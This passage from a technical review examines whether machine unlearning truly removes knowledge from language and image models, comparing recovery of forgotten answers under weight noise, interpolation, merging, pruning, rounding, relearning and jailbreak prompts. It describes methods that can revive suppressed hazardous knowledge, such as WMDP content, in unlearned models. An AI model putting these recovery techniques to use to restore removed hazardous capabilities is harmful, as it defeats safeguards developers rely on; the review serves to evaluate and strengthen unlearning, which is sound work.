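| Gradient ascent with a retain-set penalty, 1% | 0.503 | 0.517 | 0.521 | 0.526 | 0.401 | 0.298 | 10% |
| GradDiff, 1% | 0.525 | 0.532 | 0.551 | 0.568 | 0.426 | 0.259 | 21% |
| Training to refuse, 5% | 0.212 | 0.256 | 0.276 | 0.253 | 0.204 | 0.128 | 12% |

All four curves rise and then fall below their starting points. Chen and colleagues report that stronger noise turned the output into random characters, so the fall probably comes from general damage to the model.

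The rises are much less certain. The 1% forget set had only 16 test questions, and the largest gain is equivalent to one or two answers changing from completely wrong to completely right. The three models that unlearned the 1% set had also forgotten little to begin with. Noise was not clearly better than changing the prompt, either. When Chen and colleagues put related questions and answers before each question, the gradient-ascent model's overlap rose from 0.503 to 0.555 and the refusing model's rose from 0.212 to 0.281. The refusing model's score was higher than ActPert achieved at any strength.

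ActPert is also only partly a test of random noise. Averaging over several noisy questions removes much of the randomness and leaves the systematic effect of obscuring the name. If the gains are real, they are more like the effect of the learned direction in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* than the effect of its random directions.

### Training unlearning to withstand noise

Sharpness-aware unlearning tries to make forgetting robust by looking for flat regions of the forget loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, ordinary NPO leaves a model at a sharp minimum, so that the small weight changes made by relearning are enough to reverse it. The sharpness-aware version minimizes, in its standard form,

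max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + ε) + λ·L_retain(θ)

Each training step looks for the change to the weights, of length at most ρ, that would weaken the forgetting most, then adjusts the weights so that even this change does little harm. The change stands in for a relearning attack and is not random.

Random noise of length ρ is much milder than the worst change of that length. At a flat minimum, where the slope is close to zero, the worst change follows the direction of greatest curvature, while the effect of random noise depends on the average curvature over all directions. A model that can withstand the worst change should therefore also withstand random noise of the same length. But noise can be many times longer than the unlearning update before it breaks a model, and protection within a small radius doesn't show whether the model can withstand noise that large, so a model that resists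 relearning still needs to be tested with noise.

Training can also target random noise directly. The experimenter would draw fresh noise at every step and minimize the average of L_forget(θ + ε). By the curvature formula, this is approximately the same as minimizing

L_forget(θ) + (σ²/2) tr H_forget

where H_forget is the matrix of second derivatives of the forget loss. The extra term penalizes total curvature, so the training favors places where the forget loss is smooth in most directions, even if a few sharp ones remain. Those few could still let a relearning attack through. The protection would also be reliable only up to about the σ used in training. (Adding noise and then retraining the model is a different procedure, which aims to damage the stored knowledge itself.)

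Lang and colleagues used a cruder optimizer that made forgetting hold up better under rounding. It may also help against noise. They tested it against rounding and against relearning, typically 100 steps of fine-tuning, but neither test adds random noise of adjustable strength.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) introduced Random Noise Augmentation (RNA) because an unlearned model can fail on a harmless question that happens to contain words from the forget set. The paper compares these words to the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden cue that makes a model misbehave. During unlearning, RNA adds small Gaussian noise to the model's activations, not its weights, on retain-set questions, so that the model learns to answer them even when something disturbs its activations. This protects the answers the model should keep and isn't meant as a defense against weight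 noise. The attempts to recover forgotten knowledge from RNA models included fine-tuning, adversarial prompts and reading the model's intermediate values, but none of these tests whether random noise in the weights brings the forgotten answers back.

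## How far back toward the original must the weights move before the answers return?

Interpolation always brings the answers back by α = 1, where the weights match the original model's, so only smaller values of α are informative. If the answers return at α = 0.1, undoing a tenth of the unlearning update was enough to revive them. The test is mainly diagnostic, because anyone who can interpolate already has the original model.

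Merging is an exception. People sometimes average the weights of related models to combine their skills. Suppose someone averages an unlearned model with a relative of the original, such as a version fine-tuned on medical questions, whose weights are θ_0 + η. The result is

½(θ_0 + δ) + ½(θ_0 + η) = θ_0 + ½δ + ½η

Merging the two models removes half of the unlearning update, just as at α = 0.5. The person who merges them may not know that one of them had unlearned anything, and may pass the merged model on to users who expect it to be safe. If η doesn't interfere, the interpolation curve predicts how many answers the merged model will give.

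### A steep curve can come from a smooth change

The log-odds of an answer with probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when the answer is as likely as all the alternatives together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-odds of the right answer rise in a straight line as the weights move back, from −3.5 in the unlearned model to 4.8 in the original.

| α | Log-odds | Probability |
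|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | −1.84 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | −0.18 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 1.48 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 3.14 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 4.80 | 0.99 |

The probability passes one half at α = 3.5/8.3, or about 0.42. The log-odds rise at a constant rate throughout, as expected for a small update, because small changes to the weights shift the model's scores roughly in proportion. But about 70% of the probability's total rise happens between α = 0.2 and α = 0.6, so a plot of probability alone seems to show an abrupt change in the middle. It therefore helps to plot the log-odds as well.

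The crossing point also depends on how far unlearning lowered the answer's log-odds. If the log-odds rise linearly from −a in the unlearned model to b in the original, the probability passes one half at α = a/(a + b). With the same b, starting from −10 instead of −3.5 moves the crossing from 0.42 to 0.68. Gradient ascent keeps lowering an answer's probability after the answer has become improbable, so it could appear more resistant than NPO on this measure without having removed any more knowledge. A fair comparison would stop both methods at the same forget-set score.

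### Interpolation in language models

Most of the evidence on interpolation comes from image classifiers. The only published test on unlearned language models appears to be in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026). They unlearned with gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU, and used MUSE to test models along the straight line from the original weights to the unlearned ones.

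As the weights moved from the original toward the unlearned model, the models could stay close to the original for much of the way and forget strongly only past some threshold. Moving the weights back can therefore return the answers well before α = 1. Cheng and Amiri don't say at what α this happens.

The threshold may come from how answers are scored rather than from the weights. In the example above, the right answer stays more likely than all the alternatives for the first 58% of the way from the original, although the log-odds fall steadily. A score that measures overlap between the model's text and the true text would hardly change over that stretch. Cheng and Amiri used overlap scores on MUSE, so a smooth change in the weights could have produced the same pattern.

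They also found that verbatim memorization fell before the ability to answer questions about the content did, and they conclude that unlearning suppresses the wording before the knowledge. As the weights move back toward the original, the model can answer questions before it can recite passages. Testing a merged model only for recited text could therefore miss the recovery.

But length may explain part of this order. If a model has a 0.95 probability of picking each token correctly, it completes a three-token answer correctly 86% of the time and a fifty-token passage only 8% of the time. A small drop in that probability therefore disrupts recitation long before it disrupts short answers, even if both depend on the same stored knowledge.

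A similar caution applies to TOFU, where text overlap changed earlier and more smoothly than forget quality, the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. With enough questions, this p-value stays near zero until the two models are nearly indistinguishable, so we expect it to change late and suddenly.

#### Moving toward the retrained model

Cheng and Amiri also interpolated between unlearned models and retrained ones. An advantage of this as a test of recovery is that the retrained model never learned the answers, so if the right answers appeared partway between the two, the information would have to come from the unlearned model.

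For every method except NPO, the forgetting scores did not change smoothly along this line, even when utility was similar at both ends. Cheng and Amiri take this as a sign that most unlearning methods work by a different mechanism from retraining. But only a rise toward the original model's scores would show that answers had returned, and they don't say in their discussion whether the scores moved that way.

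### Loss barriers in image classifiers

A loss barrier is a stretch of high error on the straight line between two sets of weights. For example, two networks may each classify images well while the average of their weights classifies them badly. In unlearning, the retain set is the best data for detecting a barrier, because the original and unlearned models should both do well on it, while the unlearned model is meant to do worse on the forget set.

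*From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025), is the main study of barriers between original and unlearned models. It mostly uses ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In the main experiment, the forget set was 500 atypical pictures of airplanes. Typical airplanes would leave nothing to recover, because a retrained model recognizes them anyway. The retrained model recognized the atypical ones slightly less than half the time.

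The researchers first tested relearning by fine-tuning each unlearned model for ten epochs (passes through the training data) on the retain set alone, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. With several methods, accuracy on those pictures rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. The retrained model's accuracy stayed just under 50%. The vulnerable methods included SCRUB, which trains a model to match the original's predictions on the retain set and differ from them on the forget set, and Circuit Breakers, which pushes the model's activations on the forget set away from the original's.

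They then measured accuracy along the line from the original model to each of the others. They found no barrier between the original and the SCRUB model, but a high one between the original and the retrained model, even though those two had started training from the same random weights. They also found barriers for Catastrophic Forgetting and L1 Sparse, two methods with some resistance to relearning. Both fine-tune on the retain set with a penalty that shrinks the weights. Catastrophic Forgetting penalizes the squares of the weights, and L1 Sparse penalizes their absolute values.

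A barrier makes it harder to tell from the interpolation curve when the forgotten answers return. Inside the barrier, the network also fails on the retain set, so a low score on the forgotten pictures isn't evidence of forgetting. The retrained model's curve can't be a benchmark for how late the answers should return, because the models midway between the retrained and original weights barely work.

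#### Distance predicted resistance better

Siddiqui and colleagues also measured how far unlearning moved the weights, ‖δ‖. Methods that moved them farther generally resisted relearning better, and the most vulnerable methods had moved them only a short way. They found that this distance predicted vulnerability more reliably than the other measure did.

One of their own methods, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), created a larger barrier than the other unlearning methods but kept the weights relatively close to the original. On CIFAR-10, it resisted relearning less well than the methods that moved the weights farther. But it resisted well on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

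Barriers are weak, probably because fine-tuning doesn't have to follow a straight line. Earlier research on mode connectivity, which Cheng and Amiri summarize, found that curved paths of low error often connect separately trained networks. A point of high error on the straight line may therefore be easy to go around.

These results may not apply to language models, which are hundreds of times larger and learn facts rather than ten labels. The image networks also did not recover when the researchers rounded the networks' weights.

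### When no point on the line is useful

Shi and Wang (2026), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, also interpolated between an original image classifier and unlearned versions of it, but found no useful model in between. This seems at first to contradict the finding that SCRUB leaves no barrier. They attribute their result to loss barriers that a straight line can't avoid, though they don't report measuring one.

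The two groups used the same kind of endpoints, but Siddiqui and colleagues wanted to know whether the models along the line still worked, while Shi and Wang looked for one that was closer to the retrained model than the unlearned endpoint was. Such a model may not exist even on a line without barriers.

Barriers seem unnecessary to explain the failure, judging by their own numbers. They removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10's training pictures, and a model retrained without these pictures classified 89.5% of them correctly. In their main comparison, the three unlearning methods used for the interpolation test still classified 95.9% to 99.9% of them correctly. The original model was presumably near 100%, so if accuracy changed smoothly between the unlearned model and the original, it would never fall to 89.5%, and every step back toward the original would make the already incomplete unlearning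 worse. This is consistent with their finding that the unlearned endpoint was always the best model on the line.

The random forget set also left little to observe, because the original and retrained models differed by only about ten points on it, compared with about fifty on the atypical airplanes.

Shi and Wang replaced the straight line with a curve:

(1 − t)²θ_0 + 2t(1 − t)θ_c + t²θ_u

Here t runs from 0 at the original to 1 at the unlearned model, and θ_c is a third set of weights that bends the path. θ_c is trained so that models along the curve do well on the retain set and badly on the forget set. With an unlearned model from NegGrad+, an image-classifier counterpart of GradDiff, the best model on the curve differed from the retrained model by an average of 1.0 points, compared with 3.0 for NegGrad+ alone. But shaping the curve requires further unlearning, so this method can't test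 how the finished unlearned model responds to a disturbance.

### Moving the weights farther away

Siddiqui and colleagues turned their two measures into three methods for making forgetting last:

- Weight Distortion adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02 to every weight, then trains on the retain set.
- Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set while an extra term in the loss rewards distance from the original weights.
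- CBFT trains on both sets to raise the error at the midpoint between the original and the current model, while keeping the current model's error on the retain set low.

The noise alone in Weight Distortion moves ResNet-18's weights by about 0.02 × √11,000,000, or 66. This noise is 20 times as strong as the noise that cut ResNet-50's accuracy by more than half in Alkhatib and colleagues' tests. Training on the retain set, which excludes the forgotten pictures, then has to repair the network. Weight Distortion is therefore closer to partial retraining than to tests that add noise without repairing the model.

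The table compares it with Catastrophic Forgetting on CIFAR-10. Relearning here means fine-tuning on the retain set alone.

| Method and length of unlearning | Test accuracy | Forget-set accuracy | Test accuracy after relearning | Forget-set accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Forgetting, 1 epoch | 93.8% | 100% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Catastrophic Forgetting, 100 epochs | 88.2% | 41.8% | 92.8% | 66.1% |
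| Weight Distortion, 1 epoch | 84.5% | 43.5% | 90.1% | 61.1% |
| Weight Distortion, 100 epochs | 86.0% | 45.8% | 89.6% | 58.6% |

Catastrophic Forgetting needs many epochs, whereas Weight Distortion works after one but lowers accuracy on new pictures. Its test accuracy is eight to nine points below that of the model in the first row, which is close to an untouched model, since it still classifies the whole forget set correctly. Relearning restores about half of that loss. Among the methods Siddiqui and colleagues tested, those most resistant to relearning had the lowest test accuracy.

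Even with Weight Distortion, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose by 13 to 18 points, while the retrained model's accuracy on them barely changed. Some trace of the pictures may therefore have survived. But test accuracy also rose by four to six points, so part of the increase may be due to a damaged network getting better at recognizing airplanes.

The distance term was less dependable. It failed on ResNet-34, which has almost twice as many weights as ResNet-18, when the researchers reused the settings from ResNet-18. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the model trained with the distance term forgot too little for a relearning test to be informative. It still classified 84.4% of the forget set correctly after unlearning, compared with 67.5% for the retrained model.

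Cheng and Amiri tried a related remedy on a language model. They trained a curved path between two models that had unlearned with NPO, then averaged the weights of both ends and three models in between. The averaged model's unlearning withstood fine-tuning on Wikipedia text better than ordinary NPO's did. Cheng and Amiri also credit averaging with better forgetting because accuracy on WMDP fell from 24.1% to 21.5%, though both scores are no better than guessing.

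### Does it matter which weights move?

Distance from the original weights can't be the whole explanation, because random noise can move a model any distance while ruining it. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distance Is Not Enough* that robustness to relearning depends on which weights the update changes. It should change weights that matter for the forget set and spare those that matter for the retain set.

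During fine-tuning, the gradient of each weight in a linear layer is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. If that input is close to zero on all of the retain set, fine-tuning on the retain set barely changes the weight, so any change that unlearning made to it stays in place. This protection weakens if the attacker also fine-tunes on some of the forgotten material, which makes those inputs active again.

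To measure this, they give each weight w two importance scores:

F = |w| · x_f / x_r and R = |w| · x_r / x_f

where x_f and x_r are the typical sizes of the weight's input on the forget set and the retain set. Their predictor, the Forget–Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), is

cos(F, δ²) − cos(R, δ²)

where δ² is the list of squared weight changes. It is high if the largest changes fall on weights that matter more for the forget set. (A difference between two such cosines can't exceed 1, but the paper reports values up to 9.2, so it must use a different scale for them.)

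The comparison of FRAG with distance used TOFU and Llama models with one billion and three billion weights. In the table, recovery is the rise in extraction strength after relearning, averaged over three kinds of attack and three forget-set sizes.

| Method | 1B: distance | 1B: FRAG | 1B: recovery | 3B: distance | 3B: FRAG | 3B: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.193 | 1.36 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
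| GradDiff | 0.57 | 0.003 | 0.198 | 0.94 | 0.005 | 0.267 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 1.51 | 0.002 | 0.106 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.004 | 0.420 | 1.49 | 0.007 | 0.284 |
| Selective Pruning | 120.6 | 0.393 | 0.079 | 191.9 | 0.941 | 0.204 |
| Forget–Retain Pruning | 111.5 | 3.159 | 0.029 | 182.2 | 3.538 | 0.049 |

The last two methods unlearn by deleting weights. Selective Pruning removes neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Forget–Retain Pruning, which Chen and colleagues propose, removes individual weights instead of neurons.

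The 3B model gives the clearest evidence that the distance unlearning moves the weights doesn't determine how much returns. Selective Pruning moved the weights about 127 times as far as NPO did, yet almost twice as much returned after Selective Pruning. In the 1B model, NPO and RMU moved the weights about equally far, but more than three times as much returned after RMU.

Chen and colleagues also calculated the rank correlations of FRAG and distance with recovery, leaving out models that had collapsed. A good predictor of resistance should have a correlation close to −1. Across 30 models, the correlation was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. When the models made by their own pruning method were also left out, FRAG's correlation was still −0.74, while distance's weakened to −0.10.

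The table supports FRAG less than these correlations suggest. Among the four methods that don't delete weights, those with higher FRAG values recovered more, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues predict. RMU had the highest value of the four in both models and recovered most. The negative correlation probably comes from the contrast with the pruned models and from differences in forget-set size. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG separates concentrated updates from diffuse ones much better than it ranks the diffuse ones.

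A test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct doesn't settle the dispute either. After fine-tuning on the retain set, the model unlearned with RMU regained about 7 of the 10 percentage points it had lost on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, while the models unlearned with the two pruning methods regained nothing. But pruning had also moved the weights about 17 times as far as RMU had, so distance could also explain the difference. Forget–Retain Pruning caused the most forgetting and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 78.8% to 66.8%.

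Siddiqui and colleagues' results are compatible with this criticism. Their noise method trains the network on the retain set after adding noise to its weights, so a collapsed model doesn't count as a success. Moving the weights far from the original probably helps if fine-tuning can't easily reverse the move, which depends on its direction as well as its length.

### Scaling the unlearning update

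Developers also use the straight line to carry out unlearning. Ilharco and colleagues introduced this approach, called task arithmetic, in 2022. As Shi and Wang describe it, the developer fine-tunes the original model further on the forget set and records the change in the weights, τ. Subtracting a multiple of that change gives the unlearned model:

θ_u = θ_0 − cτ

The unlearning update is δ = −cτ, so moving the weights a fraction α of the way back to the original gives θ_0 − (1 − α)cτ, which is the same as reducing the multiplier from c to (1 − α)c. A developer who tries several values of c is therefore already measuring points on a recovery curve. Values larger than the one used for the unlearned model extend the line past that model, which usually means more forgetting and more damage.

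Sometimes no multiplier works well. For one network trained on the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet dataset, Shi and Wang had to set c to 0.1 because larger values badly reduced accuracy on other images. The resulting model still classified 99% of the forget set correctly, compared with 55% for the retrained model. They attribute this to weight entanglement, which means that τ also changes the model's predictions on images outside the forget set.

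A better choice of τ may help. In *Model State Arithmetic for Machine Unlearning*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) calculate τ from a checkpoint saved before the model saw the forget set. They subtract a multiple of τ from the final model and, when a retain set is available, add a multiple of a similar change learned from retain-set examples. On TOFU's 1% forget set, they asked GPT-4o which of several candidate answers was closest to the model's own. GPT-4o chose an answer other than the true one for 55% of questions when τ came from the model that had already learned the authors, for 78% when τ came from the base model, and for 93% with the retrained model. The set has only 40 questions, so the gain from using the base model is about nine answers.

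Rezaei and colleagues choose the multipliers using validation data. Shrinking them all together in steps would trace the recovery curve for each of these models without further training.

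## Does surviving these disturbances show that the knowledge is gone?

Surviving these disturbances does not show that the knowledge is gone. An unlearned model that does not give the forgotten answers under noise, pruning or rounding may still give them after some fine-tuning. A failure is much stronger evidence that the knowledge remains, because answers that return under such a disturbance must normally have been in the unlearned weights already. But a score can also rise for other reasons.

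### What a recovery proves

Let A be the forgotten answers and θ′ the disturbed weights. If an experimenter makes θ′ from θ_u with nothing but random numbers or a fixed rule, then

I(A; θ′) ≤ I(A; θ_u)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality, and it is the formal reason why answers that return under noise, magnitude pruning or rounding must already have been in θ_u, unless the model could have guessed them.

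The inequality doesn't cover interpolation, because a returned answer could come from θ_0 even at α = 0.1, when θ_0 makes up only a tenth of the mixture. It may not cover pruning with Wanda or SparseGPT either, because if their sample text includes forget-set material, the pruned weights may contain information from it.

The experimenter can also introduce information, because picking the best of many noise draws requires knowing the right answers. If a model only guesses on a test of 100 four-choice questions, the best of 1,000 draws could typically get about 39 right.

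The inequality also doesn't identify which information was in the weights. Suppose that unlearning hazardous biology also suppressed some ordinary biology, and that pruning restores only the ordinary part. If the model can then rule out two wrong options on 40% of the questions, its accuracy rises from 25% to 35% (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25) without recovering any hazardous facts. WMDP biology scores in Wang and colleagues' pruning tests rose by 7 to 10 points, no more than in this example. General knowledge fell in the same tests, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

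A retrained model is the best control for such educated guesses, but none exists for WMDP. Free-form questions help because they give the model no options to eliminate. Fan and colleagues added such questions to their WMDP tests for a different reason. They found that multiple-choice questions often overstate how well unlearning worked.

#### Refusals and collapsed models

Some unlearning methods train a model to refuse, and a disturbance may damage the refusal. Suppose a model refuses 80% of four-choice questions and guesses on the rest, so that it scores 5%. If noise stops the refusals, it guesses on every question and scores 25%. The 20-point gain only brings the model up to chance, so it does not show that knowledge was recovered. A retrained model would score about 25% with or without noise, so the experimenter has to compare final scores as well as gains.

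If the model gives correct, specific answers once the refusals stop, the recovery is real. The refusal had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

A collapsed model can even get a perfect score. When Siddiqui and colleagues rounded the weights of their image classifiers very coarsely, accuracy on the forgotten pictures jumped to 100% in most cases. The networks had begun to label every picture an airplane, and all the forgotten pictures showed airplanes. Such a network is right only 10% of the time on a balanced test set with ten classes, so the error is obvious in a plot that includes test accuracy.

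### Knowledge that rounding doesn't reveal

The same image classifiers also show the opposite error. With finer rounding, accuracy on the forgotten pictures stayed at its post-unlearning level until the networks collapsed at close to 8 bits. Rounding alone would therefore suggest that the unlearning had worked, but for several unlearning methods, fine-tuning on only the retain set had brought accuracy on those pictures back to nearly 100%, so the weights must still have held traces of them.

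Siddiqui and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack, a test of whether a network was trained on a particular picture. Against SCRUB, one of the unlearning methods that fine-tuning reversed, the attack was correct 51.6% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. So two standard checks failed to detect knowledge that fine-tuning brought back.

They suggest that rounding the weights revives answers in language models because unlearning changes each weight so little that rounding erases the change. In a small classifier, the changes may be so large that any rounding coarse enough to erase them would also break the network.

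#### A language model that only fine-tuning restored

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, report a similar contrast in Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights. They used gradient ascent to process 100 unlearning requests in a row, for abstracts of scientific papers and for computer code. The table shows the model's accuracy on this material after each attempt to restore it.

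| Attempt | Forget-set accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.90% |
| None (unlearned model) | 0.00% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.00% |
| Five examples from the forget set in the prompt | 0.01% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.03% |
| A jailbreak prompt | 0.03% |
| Fine-tuning on the forget set | 78.21% |

But this is weak evidence about rounding, because the unlearning had ruined the model. At a slightly lower learning rate, the same procedure had already cut accuracy on the retain set from 65.5% to 6.2%, and on school mathematics from 39.6% to zero. Rounding can cancel a small update, but it can't repair damage this severe. A developer wouldn't release a model this damaged, so the result is also weak evidence about models that still work.

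The fine-tuning that produced the 78.21% accuracy used the forgotten texts themselves, so the result isn't clear evidence of surviving memory. Xu and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the model on other text. Retain-set text equal in size to the forget set restored accuracy to 75.9%, and the same amount of unrelated text restored it to 65.7%. Neither could have taught the model the forgotten texts. But the comparison doesn't include a retrained model. A model can predict much of an abstract's wording without having read it, so much of the recovery may be general language ability coming back.

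#### Rounding and relearning in 150 models

Lee and colleagues made a broader comparison, with the retrained model as a control. They unlearned 10% of the fictional authors in TOFU from a one-billion-parameter Llama model in 150 ways, using eight methods with different settings. They then tested how 20 metrics changed when they rounded the models' weights to 4 bits or fine-tuned the models for one epoch on the forget set. For each metric, they used only models that had kept at least 80% of their utility and counted as unlearned by that metric.

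Their stability scores are

Q = 1 − |m′ − m| / (|m′| + |m|)

for rounding, where m and m′ are the metric's values before and after, and

R_s = 1 − |Δ_u − Δ_r| / (|Δ_u| + |Δ_r|)

for relearning, where Δ_u and Δ_r are the changes in the unlearned and the retrained model. (They write R for this score, which is unrelated to the recovery fraction.) A value of 1 means that rounding changed nothing, or that relearning changed both models equally.

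These scores measure how steady a metric is, not how much knowledge returned, but they can be converted into rough changes in the metric. For a single model, Q = 0.93 would mean that rounding changed its score by a factor of about 1.15. R_s = 0.20 would mean that the model improved about nine times as much as the retrained model, provided it improved more. The table treats the averages over many models as if they came from one.

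| Metric | Q | Change after rounding | R_s | Change after relearning, relative to the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.970 | 6% | 0.770 | 1.6 times |
| Probability | 0.924 | 16% | 0.642 | 2.1 times |
| ROUGE | 0.934 | 14% | 0.203 | 8.9 times |
| Truth ratio | 0.996 | 1% | 0.234 | 7.5 times |

Rounding barely changed most metrics, and some fell because rounding had damaged the models' writing. Relearning changed the metrics much more in the unlearned models than in the retrained one. Both kinds of model were fine-tuned on the same answers, so the fine-tuning alone can't explain the difference.

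The factor for ROUGE probably exaggerates what survived. When a model has learned to reply "I don't know", its reply shares almost no words with the true answer, whereas a retrained model writes a sentence of the right kind. One epoch of fine-tuning gets the refusing model to write such sentences again, which raises its ROUGE score even if it gets every fact wrong. The factors for extraction strength and probability are smaller and probably more accurate.

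### How relearning can err

In an early test, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others, to avoid teaching the models the answers. The models regained 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning. This result only covers methods from 2024, but the design is still good as long as the tested facts can't be inferred from the ones used in fine-tuning.

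Relearning can also miss knowledge if the fine-tuning is too short, which makes the forgetting look permanent. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the ruined Yi-6B model on a tenth of the unrelated text, its forget-set accuracy stayed at 0.02%. It reached 6.5% with three tenths of the text and 65.7% with the full amount.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the text used. Fan and colleagues compared twelve unlearning methods on WMDP. Methods that push the model's predictions away from the original's, such as NPO, generally resisted fine-tuning on forget-set material better, while methods that scramble the activations, such as RMU, resisted fine-tuning on unrelated tasks better. RMU's advantage is only relative, since Łucki and colleagues needed few unrelated examples to undo it. Resistance to prompt attacks was more closely associated with resistance to fine-tuning on forget-set material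 than with resistance to fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.

A model can also fail to relearn because unlearning has destroyed the model itself. Handling 100 unlearning requests with gradient ascent at a higher learning rate left Yi-6B at 0.0% on both the forget set and the retain set. Fine-tuning on the entire forget set then raised these scores to only 2.1% and 1.8%.

Xu and colleagues found one case of "seemingly irreversible" forgetting in a model that still worked. They combined GradDiff with WAGLE, which restricts the update to the most influential weights. Forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. The same kind of fine-tuning had worked well on the ruined model, so the test could detect a recovery. But retain-set accuracy had also fallen, from 65.5% to 51.4%, and the test used no text from the forget set. In their main experiments,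 a tenth of that set had been enough to restore performance.

### Reading the activations

Lee and colleagues' own metric, the Unlearning Depth Score, looks for knowledge without changing any weights. It uses activation patching, which means copying activations from one model into another to see what the receiving model can do with them. The receiving model is the original, which knows the answers. Lee and colleagues first record the log-probability that it gives to the words that carry a fact. Then they work through the layers one at a time:

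1. They replace the original model's activations, at the positions where it predicts those words, with the retrained model's. The drop in log-probability is D_r. A large drop means that the original model's activations at that layer carry knowledge that the retrained model lacks.
2. They do the same with the unlearned model's activations, which gives a drop of D_u.
3. They divide D_u by D_r and limit the result to between 0 and 1.

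The depth score is the average of these ratios, weighted by D_r, over all layers where D_r exceeds 0.05. A score of 0 means the original model works as well with the unlearned model's activations as with its own, and a score of 1 means it works no better with them than with the retrained model's. In one example, D_r at the last layer was 1.713 and D_u was 0.436, so the ratio was 0.25 and about three quarters of the knowledge was still readable there.

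To check the depth score's scale, Lee and colleagues measured it on models trained without some of the forgotten authors. A 1B model trained without a tenth of the forget set scored 0.15, and one trained without half of it scored 0.50. They also compared 30 models trained on the forget set with 30 that were not. If we pick one model at random from each group, the one not trained on the forget set has the higher depth score about 97% of the time. A cutoff of 0.77 separated the groups best.

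By that standard, most unlearning is incomplete. Lee and colleagues chose the best settings for each of the eight methods without looking at the depth score. Only two of the resulting models scored above 0.77. UNDIAL's scored 0.87, and AltPO's, which was trained to prefer plausible false answers, scored 0.82. NPO reached 0.62 and GradDiff 0.52. IdkNLL, which trains the model to say "I don't know", reached 0.25.

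A model's overall score can hide large differences between questions. In one IdkNLL model, yes/no questions averaged 0.62, while questions asking for names, titles and other details averaged less than 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" changes the model more deeply for yes/no questions because it works as a denial of the answer, whereas it has no connection to a person's name.

Patching can also detect knowledge missed by the logit lens, a simpler method that converts each layer's activations directly into word predictions. In a model trained to refuse with IdkDPO, the fact that an author writes historical fiction was 80% erased according to the logit lens, but its depth score was 0.21. The refusal training had apparently changed the form of the activations, but the original model's later layers could still decode them.

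The depth score will also be high if unlearning distorts the activations so much that even those layers can't use them, even if the knowledge survives in a form that only the unlearned model can use. Fine-tuning could then still bring it back.

The depth score was steady under both disturbances, with a Q of 0.968 and an R_s of 0.900. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that the score already measures the knowledge that fine-tuning would expose, and that developers could therefore skip the fine-tuning tests. Steadiness alone doesn't establish that. A direct check would compare each model's depth score with how many answers later returned.

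### A method that resists relearning

*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents JensUn, a method it describes as almost irreversible. JensUn trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea" and to keep its original predictions on the retain set. Both training objectives use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and has an upper limit.

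The main benefit comes at the start of training. Suppose the model gives the next token of "No idea" a probability of q. With the more common KL divergence, the gradient with respect to the token scores has a total size of 2(1 − q). With the Jensen–Shannon divergence it is

q(1 − q) · log((1 + q)/q)

At q = 0.001, these are about 2.0 for the KL version and 0.007 for JensUn. JensUn therefore starts with tiny changes, while the KL version makes large ones before the retain loss has begun to counteract them. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the model trained with the KL version lost much of its general ability early and never regained it.

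For a strict test of forgetting, they wrote 15 paraphrases of each question and asked each one both alone and after three unrelated questions with answers. A fact counted as remembered if the model answered any version correctly. On their set of little-known facts, a Llama model with three billion weights scored 0% after unlearning with JensUn. For other methods, this test raised accuracy on the forget set by up to 43% compared with asking each question once.

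Such a count needs questions whose answers are very hard to guess. If each of 30 versions had an independent 2% chance of guessing the answer correctly, a model that retained none of the facts would appear to retain 45% of them. Luck can't explain JensUn's score of zero, because lucky guesses can only raise the score.

Singh and colleagues unlearned a model with JensUn for 400 steps. They report little recovery when they then fine-tuned it on other topics or on the retain set, and little or no recovery of the remaining facts when they fine-tuned it on part of the forget set or rounded its weights to 8 or 4 bits. JensUn was the only method in their comparison that resisted relearning.

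The developers ran these tests on their own method, and training settings may account for part of its advantage. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, raising NPO's learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 increased its depth score by 0.20. JensUn, like IdkNLL, teaches the model to refuse, and IdkNLL left nearly all the names and titles readable. Measuring JensUn's depth score would help show whether its refusal goes deeper than IdkNLL's.

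### Three invented results

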